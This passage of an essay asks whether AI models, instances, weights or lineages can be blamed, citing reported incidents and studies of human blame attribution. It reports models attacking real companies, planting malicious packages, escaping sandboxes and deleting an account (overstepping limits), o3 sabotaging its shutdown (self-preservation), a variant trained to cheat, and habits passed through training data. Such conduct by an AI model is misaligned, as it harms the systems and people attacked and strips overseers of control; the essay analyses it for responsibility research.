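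3. The owner hands the certificate to an AI manager, which can give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to a certain sum.
4. The A-corp can own money and computing power, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI needs such resources to achieve almost any goal, so the manager has a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that want the same things.
5. Some managers will choose badly. Their A-corps will waste their resources and go out of business, and those that survive will tend to be the ones that pursue consistent goals.
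6. When an A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from resources its AIs want to use. They therefore have a reason to take precautions, even if they care nothing for the law.

The public register provides thin identity, and the incentives and competition are supposed to produce thick identity. The proposal works only if, among other things, AIs are competent enough to take fines into account when they plan and courts can enforce those fines.

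In the resampling results, a reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, so a warning about damages might fade too during a task of nearly two thousand actions. Mythos 5 also kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and an agent that believed this would have little reason to fear a real court.

Even if A-corps worked perfectly, Wallace's objection to Schlick would still apply, because a fine that only steers an AI leaves out the attitude involved in blame. In Strawson's terms, such a fine treats the AI as something to manage. But McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their results. If that is right, Strawson is closer to Arbel and colleagues than he seems, because good results could justify the practice of blaming even though people aren't thinking about results when they blame a particular wrongdoer.

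In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) argues that legal responsibility is a human construction and does not require proof that an AI is a "real" agent. Arbel and colleagues likewise argue only for making AIs liable, so people who want to blame an AI need a further argument.

### The instance, the weights or the character

Someone who blames "Opus 4.7" for an attack might mean the instance that carried it out, the weights, or Claude, the character Anthropic trains its models to have. Duffy leans towards blaming the instance. Today's models remember little or nothing from one conversation to the next, and can behave quite differently in each. Duffy compares blaming one instance for another's act to blaming a person for what they did in a parallel universe, of the kind some physicists think quantum events create. If the two histories split long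 ago, blaming the person seems unfair.

Duffy allows that responsibility may carry over between very similar branches, which is a problem for blaming only the instance. The four runs of Opus 4.7 that attacked the same real company had the same weights and the same task, and none of them influenced the others. When four people independently make the same bad choice, we look for something they have in common, and here that was the weights. A developer can also correct the weights, whereas the instance is gone once its task ends.

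But weights alone don't explain everything a copy does. The research model stopped its attack in the original run, while nearly 95% of the re-runs from that moment didn't stop within ten actions. If anything deserves credit for stopping, it is hard to see how the weights could, since they usually led the model to carry on.

Even a single instance can be less unified than it seems. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to upload the malicious package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first *compaction*, in which a summary replaces a transcript that has grown too long. It then jumped to about 40% after the second. If an instance's beliefs can depend on how its transcript was last summarised, it would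 be strange to hold the instance fully responsible for them.

One reason to blame the character is that users deal with Claude or Grok, and complain to them, rather than to the model's weights. But a character can change at a user's request, and training can give models with the same name very different habits. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested ever did.

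Arbel and colleagues would choose whichever unit has coherent goals, and they look for clues in behaviour. They cite Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies, but the change of wording could have affected the models in other ways.

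The best answer may depend on the kind of blame. Attributability fits the weights, because a lasting disposition such as recklessness belongs most naturally to them. Answerability fits the instance, because only an instance can be asked why it did something and reply with knowledge of the episode. Accountability requires something that did the act, can take in the reproach and will be there to do better, and no current model clearly combines all three in a single entity.

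### Whether a model can be guilty without feeling

Many philosophers think the search is misguided because models feel nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks readers to imagine creatures that behave exactly as we do, donating to charity and betraying their friends, but have no experiences and so never feel pleased or guilty. She argues that such creatures couldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms are in much the same position. In her view, one has to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. Without feeling, values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers to rank them. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms are like.

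Véliz also holds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that "you can only programme it one way or another". That was true of many systems in 2021, but it is no longer true of language models. Researchers changed only the text they gave Opus 4.7, not its programming, between the runs in which it attacked and the runs in which it didn't. Véliz could reply that the text steered the model without being a reason *for* it. The argument would then rest entirely on the claim about feeling.

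That claim is plausible but not obvious. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can know that hurting others is wrong. They have other feelings, so the example shows only that someone can understand a harm without having suffered it. Psychopaths are a more troubling comparison, since Shoemaker holds that they cannot be held accountable because they lack empathy.

The objection also applies to companies. General Motors has no feelings of its own, so if blame requires feeling, no company can be to blame as a body, as Sepinwall accepts. A defender of corporate blame can answer that a company's employees can feel guilty on its behalf and change how it works, whereas a model has no people in it who could do so. List acknowledges a similar difference, noting that people make up a company but only create an AI system. So someone can consistently blame firms and not models,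 but only if they can explain why it matters that a firm is made up of people.

Véliz's argument is strongest against holding a model accountable in Shoemaker's sense, and much weaker against the milder judgment that Mythos 5 reasoned dishonestly or that Opus 4.7 was careless.

### Whether training excuses the model

A model's character comes from its developer's training. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. The man acts on his own reasoning, but many people feel that he isn't truly to blame. A developer shapes a model at least as thoroughly as the neuroscientists shape this man.

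One reply is that nobody chooses their starting character. Families, schools and luck shape people, and we don't usually excuse a cruel adult because his father was cruel. JoJo's upbringing seemed to excuse him only because it had left him unable to see that he was doing wrong. If a model can see that it is doing wrong when someone asks the right question, as Opus 4.7 could, its origins don't excuse it in the way JoJo's might.

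The comparison with upbringing has limits. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on early exercises designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for instance by accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked a task. Anthropic released the other, which did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped to make the model unusually misaligned. In a later experiment that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version that had practised on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released model averaged about 4.1.

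List's point that parents aren't to blame for their adult children doesn't transfer easily to developers, who have far more control than parents do. Developers can compare finished versions of a model, keep the more convenient one, and test the results before anyone gets hurt. Training may leave some room to blame the model, but the more precisely a firm chose the disposition that caused the harm, the more of the blame belongs to the firm.

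### What a sanction could reach

A commenter on *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* objects that language models can't make amends or bear penalties, and don't persist as one coherent thing. This is largely true at present. A model has no money to pay a fine and no reputation that is sure to carry over to its next conversation. An A-corp would supply the money, but nobody has set one up, and any fine would punish a corporation whose member AIs might change from week to week.

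Retraining does affect the model itself, since it alters the weights, but it is less clear whether it could ever be a punishment. If a judge had a thief's brain rewired so that he no longer wanted to steal, we would call it a treatment or an outrage, but probably not a punishment. Retraining might instead be compared to bringing up a child. Parents correct a five-year-old partly to train her and partly because they are starting to expect better of her. Combining the two works because the child can gradually come to expect better of herself.

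Duffy wants something similar for models. The essay opposes using moral responsibility to justify rewarding or punishing them, partly because Duffy doubts that anyone deserves such treatment and partly because incentives work only while humans have control. Duffy would rather tell models that they are moral agents and have them want to act well for its own sake. This answers the objection by separating blame from punishment, as we do when we blame the dead. But critics can fairly ask what purpose blame serves if it neither punishes the model nor makes anyone feel guilty. One possible answer is that it invites an apology.

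### Grok's apology and Grok's defiance

On December 28, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced and shared a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Days later, another user asked it to write a heartfelt apology. Its reply expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Several news organisations reported that Grok had apologised. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) noted that a user had requested the text and that xAI itself had acknowledged nothing.

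When a user asked for a defiant non-apology, Grok wrote that too, calling the image "just pixels" and telling anyone upset to log off, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*. Users also had it rewrite the apology in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks. Techdirt concludes that a language model can't apologise. The journalist Parker Molloy, in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, likewise argues that Grok isn't the kind of thing that can feel remorse or assign blame.

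One can reject Grok's apology without deciding whether any model could apologise. For Strawson, a person who asks for forgiveness admits that others could properly resent the attitude behind their act, and repudiates that attitude for the future. Grok's first text was worded as such an admission, but a slightly different request produced the opposite, so readers learned what the user wanted to hear and nothing about Grok's attitude. People also apologise on demand, in court or in front of a parent, and listeners discount those apologies until the person's conduct supports them.

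Grok's later conduct didn't match its apology. Days afterwards, according to a *Wired* review cited by Techdirt, it published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The instance that wrote the apology hadn't made the original picture and couldn't control the instances still making new ones. A chief executive can apologise for employees she has never met because she speaks for the company and can give them orders. Nobody had given Grok that authority, and it had no evident basis for promising a review by xAI.

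There is a little evidence that the apology was sincere. Ars Technica reported that when the comedian who posts as dril told Grok to take back the apology and insult its critics, Grok refused, replying that "my apology stands". Sincerity partly means holding to an admission under pressure. But Grok gave another user a defiant answer, so its refusal held for one conversation at most.

Blaming a wrongdoer as a way of demanding an apology has a point only if the wrongdoer can stand by the admission and act on it wherever the same temptation recurs. Opus 4.7 came somewhat closer to this in one of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. It admitted that it had no authorisation, listed things it shouldn't have done, including probably deleting a real person's account, and gave up on the task. The admission changed what that instance did next, but other copies of Opus 4.7 couldn't learn from it. A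 developer could partly fix this by giving instances a shared memory or by training the model on such admissions.

Grok's apology promised a change that only xAI could make. xAI answered reporters with an automatic message reading "Legacy media lies" (Lorenz, *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, 2026). The social network X, where the images appeared, also offered no apology and blamed the users who had asked for illegal images (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). On January 14, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

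## The case for blaming the lineage

Holding someone to account makes most sense if they will still be around to do better, and a single model often won't be. When Anthropic published its assessment of the break-ins in September 2026, Mythos 5 already had a successor, Mythos 5.1. A lineage lasts longer, and customers keep using "Claude" or "ChatGPT" from one release to the next and complain about last year's model under the same name. If the newest model could answer for what earlier ones did, a company couldn't end the matter by retiring the model at fault.

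### How institutions answer for their past

In 2008 Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologised for the country's twentieth-century policy of taking Indigenous children from their families by force. Much of this happened before Rudd was born. In *States' culpability through time*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins (2024) argues that the apology still made sense, because the state was apologising and Rudd was only speaking for it. People treat churches and companies similarly. Collins quotes the philosopher Janna Thompson, who reasons that such bodies "deliberate, decide, and act" and outlive their members, so their responsibilities seem to outlive those members too.

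A state that has changed a great deal may not be the same state that did the wrong. Sean Fleming, in *Why the Leviathan needs a leash*, separates the question of whether an act belongs to the state or only to its dictator from the question of how a state can persist when its territory, members or institutions change. A critic of Claude faces similar questions about whether the attack on the security company belongs to Claude or only to one instance, and whether Mythos 5.1 is the same Claude.

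Collins thinks a present state can be culpable for an old wrong even if a different state committed it. On this account, a state is an agent because it has a structure that fits its parts together, procedures by which it forms and changes its views, and values that give it a purpose. A present state is culpable for an old wrong to the extent that its structure, procedures and values descend, without a break, from those behind the wrong. They must also be central to the present state, and it must endorse them. By culpable, Collins means owing apology, redress and reconciliation. Those who merely benefited from a wrong may owe something, but they can't apologise for the wrong itself. Collins concludes that Australia may be culpable for Britain's invasion of the continent, even though Australia didn't exist at the time.

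The best analogy for the lineage view is a state that inherits culpability from an earlier one, because it doesn't require "Claude" to be one long-lived agent. Mythos 5.1 has different weights from Mythos 5, just as Australia has a different government from eighteenth-century Britain. A defender of the view can say that the newest model is the agent, if any model is, and that it inherits culpability along with whatever led to the earlier act. The inheritance can also be partial.

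Lineages branch, however, which complicates inheritance. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) asks which descendants of an AI system carry on its identity, including its legal obligations, after a developer fine-tunes it, copies it, or *distils* it by training another model to imitate it. A test for succession must give two descendants the same answer if they are interchangeable in everything it examines and the decision at hand treats them alike. The released Mythos 5 and an experimental version trained on more exercises about respecting boundaries both descend from one half-trained model, but the released one reasoned with more bias. Anyone who blames both for something their common ancestor did needs to say whether that difference matters.

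### Memory and acceptance

Mythos 5.1 doesn't remember what Mythos 5 did, but it can read the records, much as an institution relies on its files. Anthropic gave nine models transcripts of the incidents, presenting them as each model's own, and asked just after a harmful step whether the reasoning had been biased. Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript about 23% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 admitted it nearly every time.

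Opus 4.6, an older model, also acknowledged the bias nearly every time, so recognising it had little to do with being descended from Mythos 5. Anthropic also warns that a model's answers about another model's actions may not show how it would answer about its own.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so later Claude models may learn about the attack in training. Other companies' models may too, and nobody would think that this made them answerable. Similarly, Australians and Brazilians can read the same history of Australia, but the Australians' position is different because they are members of the state that did what that history describes, and perhaps because they accept that membership.

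Janna Thompson argues that because people make commitments they expect their descendants to honour, they should, to be consistent, bear the consequences of what their own predecessors did. This argument is hard to apply to a model that has made no such commitments, but researchers can train a model to treat its lineage as its own. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), they trained versions of several models to identify with their model family and asked what the models would want to retain. One option was to carry over the current series, including its stored earlier versions and planned successors. Depending on the model, the trained versions ranked this option first in 30% to 93% of responses, compared with 0% to 40% for the same models without the training.

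The figures show that a model can come to favour its family, but also how easily a developer can produce that attitude. We bring children up to accept their country's past, but they can reject that upbringing as adults, and the experiment doesn't show that these models could do the same. When the researchers asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated system, the trained versions chose almost exactly as they had for their own successor. That is strange for a member of a family, and it suggests that the models had learned a general view of how successors should be, with little special concern for their own.

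### Whether character carries over between versions

Even if neither memory nor acceptance makes a later model answerable, sharing a lasting character with earlier models might. Mythos 5's recklessness would then be part of Claude's character, and Mythos 5.1 would inherit some blame because it has the same disposition.

Anthropic tested this by running several Claude models through simulations of the break-ins. In the main simulation, each model had to solve a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. The researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Separate coding tasks measured how often a model tried to escape its *sandbox*, the closed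 environment where it was supposed to work.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic advises caution about the figures. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The company doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, and it is wary of ranking the models precisely. When a model did severe harm, it always wrote beforehand that something about the situation was fake, which was true because the tests were simulations. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In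 the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

These cautions weaken small differences more than large ones, so the gap between 82% and 33% is probably real, while the gap between 33% and 31% means little. On this evidence, Claude models don't share a single level of recklessness. Opus got worse on one measure and better on the other between versions 4.7 and 4.8. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in more than half its runs, but Mythos 5.1 never did. A critic could reasonably call Mythos 5 and several other Claude models reckless. But calling Claude as a whole reckless would overstate how Mythos 5.1 behaved in the sandbox tasks and understate how Mythos 5 behaved in the hacking exercise.

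Biased reasoning fell more clearly. The researchers ran eleven models through twelve scenarios, five times each, and another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Claude models from the Claude 4 generation up to Opus 4.8 averaged roughly 4.5 to 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The fall wasn't steady, because Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4. Opus 5 also scored about 4.4 early in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and improved later.

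Nobody was aiming at this improvement. Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the break-ins, and it thinks changes it had made for other reasons probably reduced such reasoning. If a man's temper improves because he started taking pills for something else, his family will be relieved, but they won't think he has repented. The improvement likewise gives little reason to think that the lineage has repented, or that the company has on this point.

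Even where successive models share a flaw, the later one may not have inherited it from the earlier one. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulated settings, which the company thinks may incline models to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Each new model could learn that habit independently from similar tasks. Collins's account requires descent, so defenders of the lineage view need evidence that something passes from model to model.

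### How one model passes a habit to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case, a silly habit in which models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

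OpenAI had trained that personality with a system that scored answers for playfulness, and the system tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, so a model can learn to imitate its own odd phrases or pass them on to later models. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. When staff searched GPT-5.5's training examples, they found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

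This is better evidence of inheritance than a shared flaw alone, because it identifies a route from one model's writing to another's training. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so some of the habit may have come from the same faulty scoring rather than from earlier models' answers. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much came from each.

Models may also pass on habits through data that seems unrelated to those habits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then removed everything except numbers from its output and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They saw the effect only when the student and teacher started from the same model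 or closely matched ones. If that held widely, models could inherit habits from others in their lineage through data that would not pass those habits to models from different families.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be much more fragile. LoRA reduces the computation needed to train a model further by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small set of adjustments to them. The effect appeared when that set was neither too small nor too large, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that opened a conversation. One student model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the same standard instruction as in training, but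 in only 12.9% when given none. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine OpenAI's training service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works. For now, ordinary reuse of model-written text is a more plausible way for a lineage to pass on habits.

Inheriting a trait doesn't mean inheriting guilt, however. A woman may get her temper from her father without being to blame for the people he hit. She does have a reason to watch herself, just as a developer that knows where a model's habits came from has a reason to watch the model. On something like Collins's account, the daughter would share her father's culpability only if she made his way of doing things her own. A model's habit of mentioning goblins plainly doesn't meet that standard, but recklessness might if a later model defended it.

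### When the law makes responsibility follow the line

In March 1969 Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder in a university laundry room in Los Angeles. The previous summer, the ladder's maker, Alad, had sold its factory, designs, inventory, name and goodwill for more than $207,000 and then dissolved. The buyers formed a new Alad Corporation, which kept making the same ladders with the same workers and didn't tell customers about the change.

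Usually a company that buys another's assets doesn't take on its liabilities. There are exceptions for a buyer that agrees to do so, a merger, a mere continuation of the old company, and a sale meant to escape its debts. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), the judges found that none of these applied, but they still held that a company in the new Alad's position was liable for defects in the old ladders. They gave three reasons:

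- The sale and dissolution had left Ray with practically nobody else to sue.
- The new company had the old designs and staff, so it could estimate the risk, insure against it and spread the cost among buyers of new ladders.
- The new company was profiting from the old one's reputation, which the old one could never have enjoyed without also being liable for its ladders.

This last reason is the closest the law comes to the lineage view. A company that trades on a product line's name shouldn't be able to disown the line's past. Suppose the maker of the kidney chatbot sold the weights, the name and the training data and then dissolved. A year later, a patient followed advice saved from the old version and was injured. A court that followed *Ray* might make the buyer pay, if it treated the chatbot as a product.

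Most American courts have refused to follow *Ray*. FindLaw's *New York Court Adopts "Product Line" Exception to Successor Corporate Liability* lists New Jersey, New Mexico and Pennsylvania as states that followed it, and reports that a lower New York court had done the same. But the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected the rule in *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006). In that case, a boy had lost parts of several fingers in a sawmill, and the business that made the sawmill was sold the next year for $300,000. The buyer advertised itself as "formerly S & W Edger Works", the old maker's name.

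The New York court answered each of the Californian reasons for making the buyer liable. The fact that an injured person has no one else to sue doesn't show why the buyer should pay. Small manufacturers often can't get insurance for another company's products or raise prices to cover the risk. The buyer has already paid for the seller's reputation, so making it liable would charge it twice. The court also feared that owners would close small factories instead of selling them. Finally, the buyer hadn't put the dangerous machine on the market and had never been able to make it safer.

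That final point is the strongest against blaming a successor. The court was discussing *strict liability*, which doesn't require carelessness, but having had no chance to prevent a harm is an even better defence against moral blame. A later model had no chance to prevent anything an earlier one did. Even in states that accept *Ray*, a change of design can defeat a claim, as it did in *Farmex v. Wainwright*, a 1998 Georgia case which the law firm Butler Snow cites. A company that had retrained its chatbot would no doubt argue that it had changed the design.

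Criminal law is harsher on successors. Mihailis Diamantis explains in *Successor Identity* that American law always makes a corporation liable for the crimes of those it succeeds, however much it has changed, and he finds this unjust. If Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde split into two bodies, most people would want to know which of them had Hyde's traits before deciding whom to punish for a murder Hyde committed. *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (Diamantis 2019) proposes a test for corporations. A court would first identify the trait that caused the crime, such as a culture of pressure or a weak system for catching misconduct, and then ask whether any present corporation has that trait by continuous descent. If so, that corporation is the criminal, but if the trait has gone, the criminal no longer exists. Changes of staff, owners or branding don't matter in themselves.

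Diamantis draws on experiments about how people judge groups. In one, people read about a school that abandoned its mission of teaching Nazi ideology and taught ordinary subjects instead. They were more likely to judge that a group had become a different group when it lost a bad defining trait like this one.

Applied to models, the test depends on whether the flaw remains, not on whether the model is still called "Claude". Mythos 5.1 would not be the same wrongdoer as Mythos 5 in the sandbox tasks, where the behaviour had disappeared. The answer is less clear in the hacking exercise, where the behaviour had fallen from 82% to 33%, and Diamantis leaves open where to draw the line when a reform is unfinished. His test covers only punishment, and he says compensating victims requires a different approach. A reformed successor might therefore escape a fine but still owe an apology, as Collins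 would probably say.

All these rules decide which company pays, and applying them to AI would make a company pay, not the model. *Ray* also doesn't address fault, so it supports the view that responsibility can follow a product line from one owner to another, but leaves open whether the line itself can be to blame.

### Who decides for a lineage

Australia could apologise because it has procedures for deciding to. Its government can look into the past, debate it, adopt an official view and change the laws, and a later government can revise the result. A corporation can also decide as a body, through its board and rules. For Collins, these procedures are part of what makes a state an agent over time. Random changes in a state's views, or changes caused by outside manipulation, undermine its rationality and so its continuity as an agent.

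A lineage has only its developer's procedures. Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release, came to regret the choice, and changed how it trained later models. Claude didn't decide any of this. On Collins's terms, retraining looks like change from outside, so each release would break the continuity that culpability needs to pass from one model to the next. The memory, the power to reform and the standing to apologise all belong to Anthropic. Someone who wants to blame the lineage and looks for whoever can respond will usually find the firm.

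A defender might answer that outsiders change institutions too, as when prosecutors pressed General Motors to accept an independent monitor in 2015. But GM's own managers agreed to the monitor and carried out the changes, and a lineage has nothing that corresponds to those managers. A lineage is more like a province whose laws are all written in a foreign capital. Its people may have done terrible things under those laws, and some of them may be to blame, but it would be odd to demand that the province itself repent of a policy it could neither adopt nor drop.

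The objection would lose force if models took a real part in deciding what their successors were like. Models already do some of the work. When Anthropic searched its records for more break-ins, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped staff find the scoring system that favoured goblins. In both cases people set the task and decided what to do with the results. The goblins passed into GPT-5.5 much as genes are inherited, without any model choosing to pass them on.

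For a lineage to have something like a government, earlier models would need a say in the aims and training of later ones, under rules that outlasted any single release. Later models would need to be able to look up those decisions, understand the reasons and reverse them under the same rules. If the developer could overwrite the result, it would still be the one governing the lineage. A developer might hesitate to give models this power, and Mythos 5 shows why. It seldom acknowledged its biased reasoning, so if it had helped to design Mythos 5.1, it might well have found nothing to correct.

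## Whether blaming the model lets the firm off

When California's attorney general refused to let OpenAI blame its machines, he assumed that blaming the models would reduce the company's share of the blame. Many people who object to blaming models seem to assume the same, including some who haven't decided whether a model could deserve blame.

Organisations do blame their machines. In 2020 Stanford's medical centre drew up a priority list for the COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 front-line resident physicians received doses, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The centre's leaders had to apologise, though they attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* uses the case to show how people in charge could make a scapegoat of an AI.

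### Dividing blame and rating it

Joo tested whether people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind. In early 2022, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much the AI could think and feel, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point in this rating, on a seven-point scale, people gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

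Joo then ran an experiment in which 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old. One version described the AI as Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. People who read that version assigned more of the blame to the AI and less to the company. The differences were small and only just statistically significant in a test for change in one direction. They would not have been significant in a test for change in either direction.

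When shares of blame have to add up to 100%, nobody can give the AI more without giving someone else less. So a smaller share for the company doesn't show that anyone thought its conduct less wrong. But the rule doesn't explain why the company's share fell and the programmer's didn't. Joo suggests that people overlook a company's part in an AI's conduct more easily than a programmer's.

Joo also asked 163 people to rate separately how much each party was at fault, on a scale from 1 to 7. This time the humanlike AI was described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. People blamed it more than an AI with no such description, but they didn't blame the company, the programmer or the government any less. Their ratings of those three rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance.

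Dividing up the blame is like asking which pupils did most of a group project, while rating each party separately is like asking how hard each pupil worked. The shares have to add up to one project, but all the pupils may have worked hard. Most worries about letting a firm off concern how badly it behaved, so the separate ratings are the better guide. Joo found no scapegoating in those ratings, though one experiment with 163 people could easily have missed a small effect. The company received more blame than the AI under both methods.

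### What happens when a developer enters the story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also used separate ratings, on scales from 0 to 100. In their story, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions. About 50 to 80 people in Britain and the United States read each version.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
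|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| The AI wants power and decides to hack the bank to get it | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| The user orders the hack; the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack; the developer had skipped security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

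People blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime than when it followed an order. Giving the AI ambitions of its own didn't increase the blame. In another version with the roles reversed, an AI told a man to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank. His blame score was 94, about 20 points higher than the AI's when it made the same decision.

The last two rows are the closest test of whether blaming a model protects its maker. The AI's blame rose from 49 to 68 when it chose the crime itself, but the developer's blame didn't fall. The developer's failing also differed between the two versions, which may have affected the ratings. Still, readers blamed both a careless company and its machine heavily.

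Blame can still shift between parties even when the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Once the story included a careless developer, the user's score fell from 50 to 36, although this user too had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. It fell further, to 28, in a version without a developer that described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. People seem to have blamed the user less when the story gave them more parties to consider, which helped the customer rather than the company. The fall from 50 to 36 should be treated with caution, because it compares groups recruited for different experiments and was only just significant.

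Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found something similar in an earlier study, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, when they asked about the parties who could be liable for a machine's wrongful act. People held the supervisor less responsible when the machine was completely autonomous than when the supervisor was overseeing it, and they held all the other parties more responsible.

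### Who takes the blame that an AI can't

A court can't find an AI at fault, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign the blame they would have given an AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases: a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI couldn't bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

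About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. That is a share of jurors, and many of them gave the AI only a small part of the fault. Across all the cases, the AI received some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts. Three jurors started with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
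| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. Juror B spread it across everyone in proportion to the fault they already had. Juror C moved it, along with some of the deployer's own share, to the user and the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of blame from the AI to the user or the victim *blame leakage*.

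How often blame leaks depends on where the AI's share ought to go. If the deployer should take all of it, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%), including Juror B's. If spreading the share in proportion is acceptable, the figure drops to 27%. Anyone who holds the product-line view should prefer the higher figure, because on that view the AI's failings are the firm's. In the experiment, one company was usually both developer and deployer, so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between the two.

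Both figures probably include some verdicts that would have changed anyway, but it is unclear how many, because no group of jurors simply answered the same question twice. In two of the cases, the researchers wrote the scenario so that the deployer's conduct didn't contribute to the harm, and moving blame to the user there may have been reasonable. But about three quarters of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the other two cases, in which the deployer had contributed.

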